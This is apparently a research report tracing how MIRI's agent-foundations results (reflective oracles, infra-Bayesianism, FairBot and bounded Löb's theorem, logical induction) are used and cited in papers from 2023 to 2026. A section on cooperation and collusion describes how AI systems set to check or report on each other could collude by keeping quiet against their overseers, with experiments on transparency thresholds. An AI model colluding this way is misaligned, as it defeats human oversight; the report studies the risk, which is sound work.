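In their 2016 paper, Leike and colleagues suggested, but did not prove, that their class also solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which players know the game and act on their beliefs without Thompson sampling. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, proved this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They showed that in a repeated game with computable payoffs, players whose prior covers the whole class end up playing close to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

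In matching pennies, the players come to choose almost at random if they care mostly about the next round. This is surprising because a Bayesian player never has a reason to randomise, as some definite choice is always at least as good. The players randomise because they use the oracle to break ties, and the oracle breaks them randomly.

An older impossibility result, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, seems to rule this out. If the payoffs change by tiny random amounts, the two actions almost never tie exactly, so rational players stop randomising and one of them becomes predictable. Wyeth and colleagues reply that such changes are not possible in their setting, where each game comes from a countable list. The oracle can also create exact ties, because some machines in the players' prior may run forever without an output and the oracle assigns the missing probability. The reply is correct,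 but it shows how much the players' agreement depends on the oracle.

Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. They speculate that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Real people who meet for the first time have no shared oracle to coordinate their expectations.

#### Cooperation between similar agents

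Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, also want agents to predict their own actions, but disagree about how such agents should behave. Their agents reason that similar agents tend to act alike, so an agent that is about to cooperate has evidence that a copy of it will cooperate too.

Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. An agent believes with probability s that its opponent is an exact copy. Otherwise, it expects the opponent to cooperate half the time, whatever the agent does. The expected payoffs are

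> cooperate: 2s + (1 − s) × 1 = 1 + s
>
> defect: 1s + (1 − s) × 2 = 2 − s

so it cooperates if s is more than one half. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues instead consider only what an action causes. Whatever the opponent does, defecting adds 1 to the payoff, so they defect even against a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a high s need not be an arbitrary assumption. Their agents prefer worlds with short descriptions, and a world with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated programs.

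They also present an agent's uncertainty about its own program as an alternative to the problematic counterfactuals in "Embedded Agency". In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that is certain to take the $5 has no sensible answer to what would happen if it took the $10. Their agents give every action some probability, so the question always has an answer, though it may be wrong. The main convergence theorem only ensures that agents do what is best according to their own beliefs, so an agent that underrates the $10 may never take it and never discover the error.

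Meulemans and colleagues extended reflective oracles and invented an alternative so that such agents could be included in their own class of hypotheses. The alternative, a "reflective universal inductor", answers questions about a single prediction model, which averages over programs that can consult the inductor. It stays closer to Solomonoff's theory of prediction than reflective oracles do because it does not assign missing probability to outputs arbitrarily. However, it requires all agents to start with the same prior and lets them plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

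Both constructions still need a shared oracle, which Meulemans and colleagues describe as a form of "precomputed consistency". They expect any practical approximation to lose the grain of truth property and do not know how much of the benefit would remain. They also leave open how an agent could safely change its own goals or decision procedure.

#### What these papers take from MIRI

The table shows the reference-list checks for the 2025 preprints. The "three oracle papers" are the 2015 and 2016 papers by Fallenstein and others, including the one on reflective AIXI.

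| Paper | Authors with a MIRI past | The three works | Other MIRI-related work | Use of MIRI results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyeth and Hutter | None found | None | The three oracle papers; Kosoy's "Infra-Bayesian Physicalism" | Discussed only |
| Wyeth and colleagues | Taylor; Leike, as a co-author in 2016 | None | The three oracle papers | In proofs |
| Meulemans and colleagues | None found | "Embedded Agency" | The three oracle papers; papers on program cooperation, Löb's theorem and decision theory | In proofs |

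Wyeth and colleagues extend the proof of the 2016 limit-computability theorem to oracles that handle more than two symbols. They thank Fallenstein for feedback. Meulemans and colleagues rely on the 2015 existence theorem for one of their two constructions, but they prove separately that their new inductor exists.

Meulemans and colleagues, a team at Google with no known history with MIRI, use a MIRI theorem to prove their own results. This is a stronger link than any in the papers on singular learning theory or computational mechanics. Of the three works, however, they cite only "Embedded Agency", to introduce the subject and list open problems, so counting citations of those works alone would miss their use of the theorem.

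A citation count would also miss Demski and Garrabrant's likely influence on Wyeth and Hutter. Wyeth and Hutter introduce AIXI by comparing it to someone playing a video game, a comparison they say is common. Demski and Garrabrant used the same comparison in 2018, but Wyeth and Hutter do not cite them, even though their paper's title and question are about embeddedness.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Reflective oracles keep the requirement that an agent's hypotheses include the true environment. Infra-Bayesianism relaxes it. A hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that the set contains every mixture of its members, and it is true if the real distribution is anywhere in the set. Guaranteed safe AI uses sets in the same way to represent uncertainty without probabilities. The agent judges a policy π under a hypothesis H by its worst case,

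> V(π, H) = the lowest expected utility of π under any distribution in H

and prefers the policy for which this number is highest.

"Embedded Agency" describes a learner that watches a fair coin but considers only the hypotheses that heads comes up one time in three or two times in three. Suppose it starts with equal confidence in both, and before each toss it can either bet $1 on either side at even odds or take a sure 10 cents. It takes the 10 cents only when heads and tails are tied. If one side leads by a single toss, the learner expects to win 11 cents by betting on that side, and its expected winnings rise towards 33 cents as the lead grows. But because the coin is fair, the bets earn nothing on average. Over 1,000 tosses, the learner makes on average almost $100 less than it would by always taking the 10 cents.

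An infra-Bayesian agent can instead use the hypothesis that the chance of heads is always between one third and two thirds, and may change from toss to toss. In the worst case, a bet on either side loses 33 cents on average, so the agent takes the sure 10 cents every time and ends with $100. Its hypothesis is true although it does not specify the coin's actual chance of heads. But if heads really came up two times in three, the Bayesian would soon be winning 33 cents a toss, while the infra-Bayesian agent would still be taking 10.

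#### Learning which of two hypotheses is true

The agent can do better by considering a second hypothesis, that the coin strongly favours heads.

| Hypothesis | Chance of heads on each toss | Worst case for a bet on heads | Sure payment | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly balanced | 33% to 67% | −33 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Biased to heads | 80% to 90% | +60 cents | 10 cents | 60 cents |

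The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but it can take the 10 cents for 1,000 tosses and count the heads. The share of heads will almost certainly be below 73% if the coin is roughly balanced, even if the chance of heads keeps changing, and above 73% if the coin is biased to heads. The agent can then follow the best policy for the hypothesis that fits.

*Regret* is the amount by which the agent falls short of what the true hypothesis guarantees. If the coin is biased, watching costs 50 cents a toss, or $500 in all. If it is roughly balanced, watching costs nothing. The total is the same however long the game lasts, so the average regret per toss is very small in a long game.

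A hypothesis can also describe much less than this. In an example from *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), it recommends one action in each state of the world and makes a single prediction about it:

> E[r + f(next state)] ≥ c

Here r is the immediate reward, f assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible next state, and c is a constant. The set contains every distribution that satisfies the inequality, and the hypothesis predicts nothing about other actions. Similarly, a commuter with no model of the other drivers or of any side street may believe that the motorway gets them to work on time at least 80% of the time. An agent much smaller than its world could hold a true belief of this kind.

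#### Regret bounds and their sources

Vanessa Kosoy, who co-developed infra-Bayesianism, is a former MIRI research associate. MIRI, where agent foundations began, and ARIA, the main funder of guaranteed safe AI, both helped to fund the 2025 infra-Bayesian work on regret bounds.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies the bandit problem, a simple setting in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. It gives an algorithm with upper bounds on its regret, and lower bounds that show how regret must grow as the problem gets harder. Unlike results that hold only in the limit, the upper bounds cap how much an agent can lose while it learns.

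*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies how hard these problems are to compute. It also explains that this kind of regret is a modest standard because the learner only has to match the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. Some related work on online learning sets a harder standard, comparing the learner with the best hypothesis in hindsight. In the coin example, an agent that takes 10 cents a toss has no regret under the "roughly balanced" hypothesis, even if the chance of heads was two thirds throughout and betting would have earned 33 cents a toss.

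These papers draw on older literature as well as on Kosoy's work. The 2026 paper on tractability traces sets of distributions to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who called them credal sets, and to Peter Walley's general theory of imprecise probability. It cites Dalrymple, presumably the designer of ARIA's programme, for examples of situations where ordinary probabilities are not enough. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* cites Kosoy's bandit paper and an introductory book on imprecise probabilities.

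*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the 2020 forum posts that introduced infra-Bayesianism, as well as work by Levi and Walley. The title claims better worst-case performance than classical RL, but infra-Bayesian agents aim for worst-case performance, so the comparison favours them.

#### What worst-case reasoning leaves open

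The agent's hypothesis, like the world models in guaranteed safe AI, has to be informative as well as true. This matters most when the environment contains other capable agents, the case AIXI could not handle.

In matching pennies, an infra-Bayesian agent does well without a shared oracle, even if it assumes that its opponent may do anything. It chooses heads or tails at random and wins half the time on average, provided the opponent cannot foresee the result.

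In the prisoner's dilemma, the same assumption leads the agent to defect and accept a guaranteed payoff of 1. If it had the hypothesis that its opponent cooperates at least 90% of the time after the agent cooperates, steady cooperation would guarantee an average of 1.8 after the first round. But the agent has to start with this hypothesis, and infra-Bayesianism does not explain why it would. Meulemans and colleagues explain why their agents expect others to resemble them, but need a shared oracle to make those expectations consistent.

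## Löb's theorem, tiling and logical induction in recent papers

An agent that can read its opponent's source code may be able to predict the opponent without a shared oracle or a lucky starting hypothesis. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this situation in 2004. Two people each submit a program to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program reads the other before it chooses. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate, and neither person could gain by submitting something else, because the other person's CliqueBot would then defect. But because the code must be identical, a single extra space in one copy makes both defect.

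In 2014, Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky proposed FairBot, a program without this weakness. It cooperates if it can find a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Its choice therefore depends on what the opponent's code does, not on how the code is written.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Levine explains how Löb's theorem resolves the apparent deadlock between two FairBots, each of which needs a proof about the other before it cooperates. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".

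1. Suppose PA has a proof of φ. Then each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate itself.
2. PA can carry out this reasoning, which only concerns what two short programs do when a proof exists. So PA proves □φ → φ.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.
4. So the proofs that the FairBots are looking for exist, and both cooperate.

If PA proves only true statements about what programs do, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

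Löb's theorem was also an obstacle to tiling. Agent A₁ needed □φ → φ as a general reason to trust its successor's proofs, where φ is the claim that some action leads to the goal. Proving such a claim does not make it true, whereas a proof that two FairBots cooperate makes them cooperate, so in the FairBot case PA can establish □φ → φ without first proving φ.

### Searches with a limit

Nobody could run FairBot as described, because against an opponent that always defects there is no proof to find and the search would never end. In 2019 Critch published a version that considers only proofs of at most k symbols and relies on a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and let φ(k) be a statement about the number k.

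> If the system proves □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for all k above some number, then for every large enough k, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

Let φ(k) be the statement that a FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. If a short enough proof of φ(k) exists, both copies find it and cooperate, so the condition holds. The theorem then guarantees a proof for large enough k, so the copies cooperate.

Many people would expect the opposite, because the proof seems to require a proof about a proof about a proof, and so on, which could never fit into k symbols. In *osgt is weird*, a short introduction to the result, Critch says it matters mainly because it is so strange. Critch wanted much more research on such games before people build many agents that can read and write code.

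The theorem gives no bound on how large k must be. Levine poses this as the survey's first open problem, asking how much longer a proof of φ can be than a proof of □φ → φ. Given a polynomial bound with explicit constants, a programmer would know how long a search to allow.

Programs can also cooperate without Löb's theorem. A program can cooperate unconditionally 5% of the time and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, but the chain ends after about 20 programs on average, and both cooperate. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer worked out in 2025 which outcomes programs of this kind can sustain. So the MIRI theorem is one way to get cooperation between transparent programs, and not obviously the most practical.

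### The correction of 2026

An AI system found a gap in the proof of Critch's theorem seven years after the theorem was published. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems for Levine in a single night. Levine asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol to check whether the problems were open, well posed and relevant to safety. While checking the problem about proof lengths, Sol found the gap, which Levine does not describe, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on July 28.

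Two formal proofs of bounded cooperation appeared in the same year, both in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The workshop paper *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) gives hand-written proofs of what happens when nine programs meet each other. A system of AI agents then re-proved 40 of the 45 results on its own. According to Levine, this work includes a version of Critch's theorem for a specially designed proof system.

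In November, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) went further in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Their programs search for proofs in PA itself, with only two extra symbols for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and their Lean proofs add no assumptions. The formalization is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents built on Anthropic's models wrote most of it in about two months.

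Critch had assumed that the system can confirm a proof of ℓ symbols with an internal proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a weaker bound, under which the length may grow like the sixteenth power of ℓ. This bound is enough because the argument only has to confirm proofs that are very short compared with k.

Even with the weaker bound, the theorem is far from practice. Suppose one of these proofs has log₂ k symbols. The sixteenth power of log₂ k stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³², so the argument would not cover any search that a real computer could finish. The true threshold may be far lower, but nobody has calculated it.

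### What else the proofs settled

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) left several match-ups open, including the one between the bounded FairBot and its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues solved it with a short symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect, so PA would have proved something false. Both searches therefore fail for every proof-length limit k, and FairBot defects while CupodBot cooperates.

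| Opponent | Bounded FairBot | Opponent's action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | A short proof exists |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects | PA does not prove falsehoods |
| A copy of itself | Cooperates | Cooperates | Bounded Löb's theorem |
| CupodBot | Defects | Cooperates | Symmetry |

The first and third rows hold once k is large enough. CupodBot loses the round because it cooperates by default when it finds no proof that its opponent will defect.

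Another result corrects a published example. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It defects against every opponent once k is large enough, although Critch, Dennis and Russell had written that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. If DIMCID could prove that it will defect, it could also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", whatever the opponent does, because the first half would be false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

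Self-fulfilling proofs can therefore lock in distrust as easily as trust. The November paper has six authors, none of them among the fourteen MIRI researchers traced earlier. It extends two results by people from MIRI, the FairBot paper and Critch's theorem, and cites both papers but none of the three works. It also mentions *Formalized Agent Foundations*, an earlier Lean library that A. M. Berns released in 2026, which covers the unbounded programs of the FairBot paper.

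### From cooperation to collusion

Barasz and colleagues treated mutual cooperation as the good outcome, but Duclaux and colleagues worry about cases in which it is bad. Some proposals for AI safety have one AI system check another's work or argue against it. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither did, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping quiet. Programs that understand each other well enough could then collude against the people relying on them.

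They therefore studied how much the programs must know about each other. Each of eight programs gets a clue that removes some fraction of its uncertainty about which program it faces. A cautious program cooperates only if it is, say, 80% sure that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. In one series with this level of caution, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the clue removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it.

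The jump is so sharp partly because the experiments used only eight programs and one payoff table. Some match-ups also depend on an unsolved problem about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption about that problem, cooperation at high transparency remained, but the single threshold disappeared. Language models also don't search for proofs about each other. The experiments support the general point that transparency between AI systems can make collusion easier, but not any particular figure for real systems.

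### Tiling and proofs that a search fails

The unsolved problem is closely related to tiling, because it concerns what a formal system can prove about itself. The FairBot paper also contained PrudentBot, which cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects, so it can exploit opponents that cooperate with everyone. To cooperate with a FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot would find no proof that the program that always defects will cooperate. That amounts to proving that PA does not prove a certain falsehood, which PA cannot do without proving its own consistency.

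Barasz and colleagues let PrudentBot make this check in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. This closely resembles one step of the tiling workaround, in which each agent trusts a successor that reasons in a weaker theory than its own.

When proof searches have a limit, the corresponding question is how many symbols PA needs to prove that it has no contradiction of at most n symbols. PA can prove this by checking every case, but that proof is far too long. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of the shortest proof grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. Duclaux and colleagues say it is still unknown whether about n symbols are enough. They constructed a bounded PrudentBot but could not determine whether it cooperates with a bounded FairBot or even with its own copy. Proving that it cooperates would require solving this open problem about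 proof length.

They do not apply any of this to an agent that builds a successor, and neither they nor Levine cite the tiling papers. Demski has continued to work on tiling and published "Understanding Trust" with Hsia and Rapoport in 2025. By then, research on tiling had moved away from agents that act only on proofs, and Demski's later project, on when one logical inductor should trust another, uses probability instead of proof. The recent papers on program cooperation still use Löb's theorem, but not to study agents that build successors.

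### Levine's survey

Levine's survey is rare in covering MIRI's results alongside natural latents and singular learning theory. Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, arranges the material by field to recruit other mathematicians. FairBot and logical induction come under logic and game theory, natural latents and condensation under probability, and singular learning theory under analysis and geometry. Each section ends with open problems for newcomers.

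Of the three works, the survey cites only "Logical Induction". The absence of "Embedded Agency" is most surprising, because a whole section is about what an agent is. Levine draws instead on economics, where an agent maximises expected utility, and on one school of neuroscience, where it tries to make its observations match its predictions and goals. Levine also discusses agents with false world models and calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the economic picture. Demski and Garrabrant had made both points central in 2018, but both are also old complaints about economic theory.

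A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that if an agent performs well under many changes to its environment, an observer who knows its goal can work out a causal model of the environment from its choices. Such a model uses some set of latent variables, which people may need to translate into their own. Wentworth and Lorell's theory of natural latents could be used for this translation, but that connects the theory to research on causality rather than to MIRI's work.

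Levine also thanks Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, for inspiring conversations, but the survey does not connect singular learning theory with FairBot or logical induction. It introduces new readers to MIRI's theorem and includes a new question about it, but omits most of the surrounding research program. A mathematician could work on the FairBot problem without learning that its inventors also wanted to understand agents that rewrite themselves.

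### Logical induction as a point of comparison

FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't. Levine suggests that a program could use logical induction instead of searching for a proof, but gives no theorem about how logical inductors would play the prisoner's dilemma. Other recent work on reasoning under logical uncertainty has mostly addressed other problems.

#### Estimates from arguments

Christiano, who co-wrote the FairBot paper, later worked on a different way to estimate unproved quantities. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues want an algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns the best estimate given those arguments. Their example is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120.

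Without further information, each digit is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate for the sum of all twenty is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. A proof that the next digit is 4 lowers it back to 90. Once the algorithm has a proof for every digit, it gives the exact sum, 78.

A logical inductor would also come to treat such digits as random, as it does distant digits of π, but only because it gives more weight to prediction methods that have done well in the past. Christiano and colleagues call this inductive reasoning and describe their own aim as deductive. Their estimator should respond to the content of an argument, even if it has never been given a similar question. They hope it could estimate how a neural network behaves from an explanation of its internal workings, even if there is no long record of similar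 cases for that particular network.

They propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Let G(Y | Π) be its estimate of a quantity Y, given the arguments in Π. If Π′ is a smaller set of arguments taken from Π, then

> G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In the example, an estimator that knows only the digit for √101 should expect its estimate to remain at 90.5 after it learns the next digit. If it expected the estimate to rise, it should raise the estimate now. This condition is close to the self-trust of a logical inductor, which comes to defer to its own future prices. Garrabrant and colleagues derived self-trust from the logical induction criterion, but here the condition is a requirement that the algorithm has yet to meet.

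This condition is harder to meet than it looks. An algorithm could cheat by recognising questions about its own estimates and treating them as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore also tried a condition that an outsider can test, namely that errors should average out over many similar problems. This worked badly too. One test problem was the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries that is very hard to compute. Three rough estimates of it are easy to combine so that errors average out, but the combined estimate can be negative even when the matrix has no negative entries and its permanent therefore cannot be. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

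Heuristic estimation contrasts with logical induction rather than extending it. Logical inductors provably exist, but nobody has yet found a general heuristic estimator with the desired properties. If one were found, it would be immediately useful for a single question, whereas the theorems about logical inductors mostly concern what happens eventually.

#### A market for claims that nobody can settle

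Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, make much closer use of the logical induction market. They restate its construction in detail and praise it highly, but they object that it does not use the words "some" and "every" in the sentences it prices. They also object that it takes a formal theory such as PA for granted, because they think a good account of belief should explain why anyone trusts PA. They would like the explanation to be that traders who rely on PA make money.

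Their own market has to handle claims that no finite amount of evidence can settle. One example is the false claim that there is a largest number, or that some x is at least as large as every y. If traders were paid each day according to whether the claim holds among the numbers checked so far, a share would look like a sure winner forever, because the largest number checked always serves as x. On day 100, for example, the claim holds among the numbers up to 100, with x = 100.

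Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh turn each share into a game. When a claim begins with "some x", the share's holder names a finite list of candidates for x. When it begins with "every y", the opponent names a finite list of challenges. Play ends when the remaining claim can be checked, and the holder receives $1 if it is true. In the example, the opponent can always answer the holder's numbers with a larger one, so the share pays nothing.

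The traders, their limited budgets and the way the market sets prices are much as in the original. The main change is to what a share pays, and its drawback is that a price no longer measures how likely a claim is to be true. A trader who is certain that some number has a property, but has no idea which number, would pay little for the share. The price instead reflects whether someone can win the game, which suits constructivists, philosophers who think that proving something exists requires a way to find it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present their market as an alternative to logical induction, but it relies heavily on logical induction's construction.

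#### The same problem without the citation

Philosophers have worked on probabilities for mathematical statements since long before MIRI existed. Hilary Putnam asked for a system that can express scientific hypotheses, and therefore arithmetic, and that gives probabilities people can use in practice. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that these aims conflict.

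Part of the conflict comes from a natural rule named after the philosopher Haim Gaifman. It says that the probability that every number has some property should equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all numbers up to n have it. The claim that PA is consistent says that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. PA can prove this for each particular number, so the rule gives the whole claim probability 1, even though PA cannot prove it. Mercier and colleagues show that applying the rule repeatedly to more complicated sentences gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth, so no such formula can define these probabilities and no program can compute them.

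*Logical Induction* had acknowledged a closely related limit in 2016, listing certainty about general laws among the properties its algorithm could not have. Mercier and colleagues then drop Gaifman's rule and require only that theorems have probability 1 and that the probability that either of two incompatible statements is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Even these probabilities cannot be computable, although some are limit-computable, like the reflective oracle of 2016. Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computability nearly useless, because nobody can tell how close a program's latest guess is to the final value.

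Mercier and colleagues end by asking how a computable probability function could learn logical facts over time. A logical inductor's prices are one answer. They can be computed each day, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that they converge to probabilities that satisfy the weaker rules. One of Mercier and colleagues' proposals is to require only that someone who has learned A, and that A implies B, can conclude B. The logical induction market already contains a rule of this kind. Once A and "A implies B" are on the list of proved sentences, B is true in every truth assignment consistent with that list, so a share in B is certain to be worth $1.

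They cite neither "Logical Induction" nor any other MIRI work. They may have known the result and thought it irrelevant, since it gives no timetable and they object to limit-computable probabilities for the same reason. But the logical induction criterion also restricts the daily prices, because no efficient trader may profit from them without limit. An arbitrary series of guesses has no such restriction. The two papers clearly share a problem, which both inherited from the literature on logical omniscience. Ten years after "Logical Induction" appeared, philosophers could still pose its central question as an open one.

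## How often the three works are cited

The 2026 paper by Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel does not cite Garrabrant's "Logical Induction". At least one of the three very probably knew of it, since Josiah Lopez-Wild co-wrote a paper on Cartesian frames with Garrabrant in 2021. A missing citation therefore does not show that an author was unaware of a work, which limits what any citation count can prove.

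### Totals and trends

A search in December 2026 found no dated total for "Logical Induction", "Embedded Agency" or the 2013 tiling paper in the automatic citation counts of Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex. This report therefore cannot give database figures for the years before and after the start of 2023. The nearest figure is the h-index of 9 that MATS gives for Demski, which means that nine of Demski's papers have at least nine citations each but doesn't show how often any particular paper is cited.

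Forum links partly fill the gap. LessWrong has a single-page version of the 2018 posts, *Embedded Agency (full-text version)*, with a dated list of the posts and comments that link to it. The list has 112 entries, the latest from May 2026. Of these, 33 are comments and six are sister-forum copies of LessWrong posts, leaving 73 separate posts.

| Year | All links | Separate posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (from November) | 4 | 3 |
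| 2019 | 20 | 6 |
| 2020 | 22 | 15 |
| 2021 | 9 | 8 |
| 2022 | 11 | 8 |
| 2023 | 23 | 12 |
| 2024 | 10 | 9 |
| 2025 | 9 | 8 |
| 2026 (to May) | 4 | 4 |

Forty of the posts date from before 2023 and 33 from after, just under ten a year in both periods. Links peaked at 23 in 2023, but 11 of these were comments or copies. So forum writers kept referring to "Embedded Agency" after MIRI changed direction and after it closed the agent foundations team.

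However, the field also grew. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data study published on LessWrong in 2026, used one combined search to count AI safety preprints and found 351 for 2021 and 3,813 for 2025. If forum writing grew at a rate close to that, a steady ten posts a year is a shrinking share of it. The links also vary in importance. Some come from technical posts, such as "Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism" (2025), and others from MIRI's own fundraising appeals.

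### Twelve papers that cite them

The sample consists of twelve papers confirmed to cite at least one of the three works. They come from a dozen full-text searches, run on 6 December 2026, of papers posted since January 2023 on arXiv, the main preprint archive for computer science and mathematics. The search terms were topics and parts of the expected references. The sample is small and favours the subjects searched for, so it shows where citations occur but not how many there are.

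Three of the papers belong to alignment theory. Christiano and colleagues cite "Logical Induction" to explain how their heuristic estimators differ from it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) cites "Embedded Agency", and *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) cites both "Embedded Agency" and the tiling paper. Two others are about universal AI, the study of idealised agents such as AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues cite "Embedded Agency", and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites "Logical Induction".

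In logic, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh build on "Logical Induction", and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) takes up the problem in the tiling paper. Of the two surveys in the sample, Levine's cites "Logical Induction" and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites the tiling paper. Of the other three papers, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* cites "Embedded Agency", and *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cite the tiling paper.

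| Field | Papers | "Logical Induction" | "Embedded Agency" | Tiling paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Universal AI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logic and philosophy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Surveys | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Theory of learning and self-improvement | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Language models | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Game theory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The twelve alignment papers contain thirteen citations because one paper cites two of the works. None of the twelve comes from singular learning theory, natural latents, computational mechanics or guaranteed safe AI, which is consistent with the reference-list checks of those programs.

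The row for game theory is empty even though researchers in that field use MIRI's mathematics more directly than most. Duclaux and colleagues build on the FairBot paper and Critch's theorem, which are not among the three works. "On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits" also cites Critch's theorem, along with the 2015 paper on reflective oracles and the mesa-optimizer paper. A count limited to the three works records one citation from that paper instead of four.

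The tiling paper is cited surprisingly often for a draft from 2013. Three of the five papers that cite it appeared between July and October 2026, all about AI systems that improve themselves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's question has become topical again as AI does more of the work of building AI. The search terms may exaggerate this renewed interest, but the paper has new readers outside the group that worked on tiling in MIRI's workshops, or at least readers who write for a different audience.

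Only four of the twelve papers have been checked for authors with past MIRI ties. One has such an author, Christiano, who co-wrote several early MIRI papers. No ties were found for Levine, for Meulemans and colleagues, or for Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh. Because the other eight papers are unclassified, the sample cannot settle whether most citations come from people with MIRI ties.

### What a count gets wrong

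#### Unequal citations

Each citation counts once, whether the cited work is central to a paper or barely matters to it. "Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents" is entirely about the Löbian obstacle and proposes logics for an agent's beliefs in which the obstacle does not arise. "Self-Reference in Large Language Models" lists the obstacle among the formal limits on self-improvement, then avoids it by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. In "Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models", the tiling paper is one entry in a very long reference list, made up mostly of recent work on language models, and may get only a passing mention.

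The length of the reference list matters too. "Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles" has only about ten references, and six of them have an author who worked at MIRI or wrote papers with its staff. That is a strong link to MIRI, but it counts the same in a database as the entry in the long survey. A work's absence from a short list is also weaker evidence that it had no influence. Wentworth and Lorell give five references in "Natural Latents", so they leave out almost everything that influenced them, whatever its source.

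#### Split and faulty records

The three works are unusually hard for software to track because each exists in several forms. Garrabrant and colleagues posted five versions of "Logical Induction" between September 2016 and December 2020, and published a shorter conference version in 2017 under a different title. The computer science bibliography DBLP has a separate record of "Logical Induction" as a technical report in a series on computational complexity. One online bibliography dates "Logical Induction" to 2020. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call the method "Garrabrant induction", so a search for "logical induction" could miss part of their discussion.

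"Embedded Agency" began as forum posts in 2018. Demski and Garrabrant also published it as a hand-drawn sequence and as a lightly rewritten preprint, and substantially revised all versions in August 2020. The preprint's record has dates from February 2019 to October 2020, which is presumably why "Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor" dates it to 2020. A database that treats the versions as different works divides the citations among them, and one that adds up the citations without checking for overlap can count the same citing paper twice.

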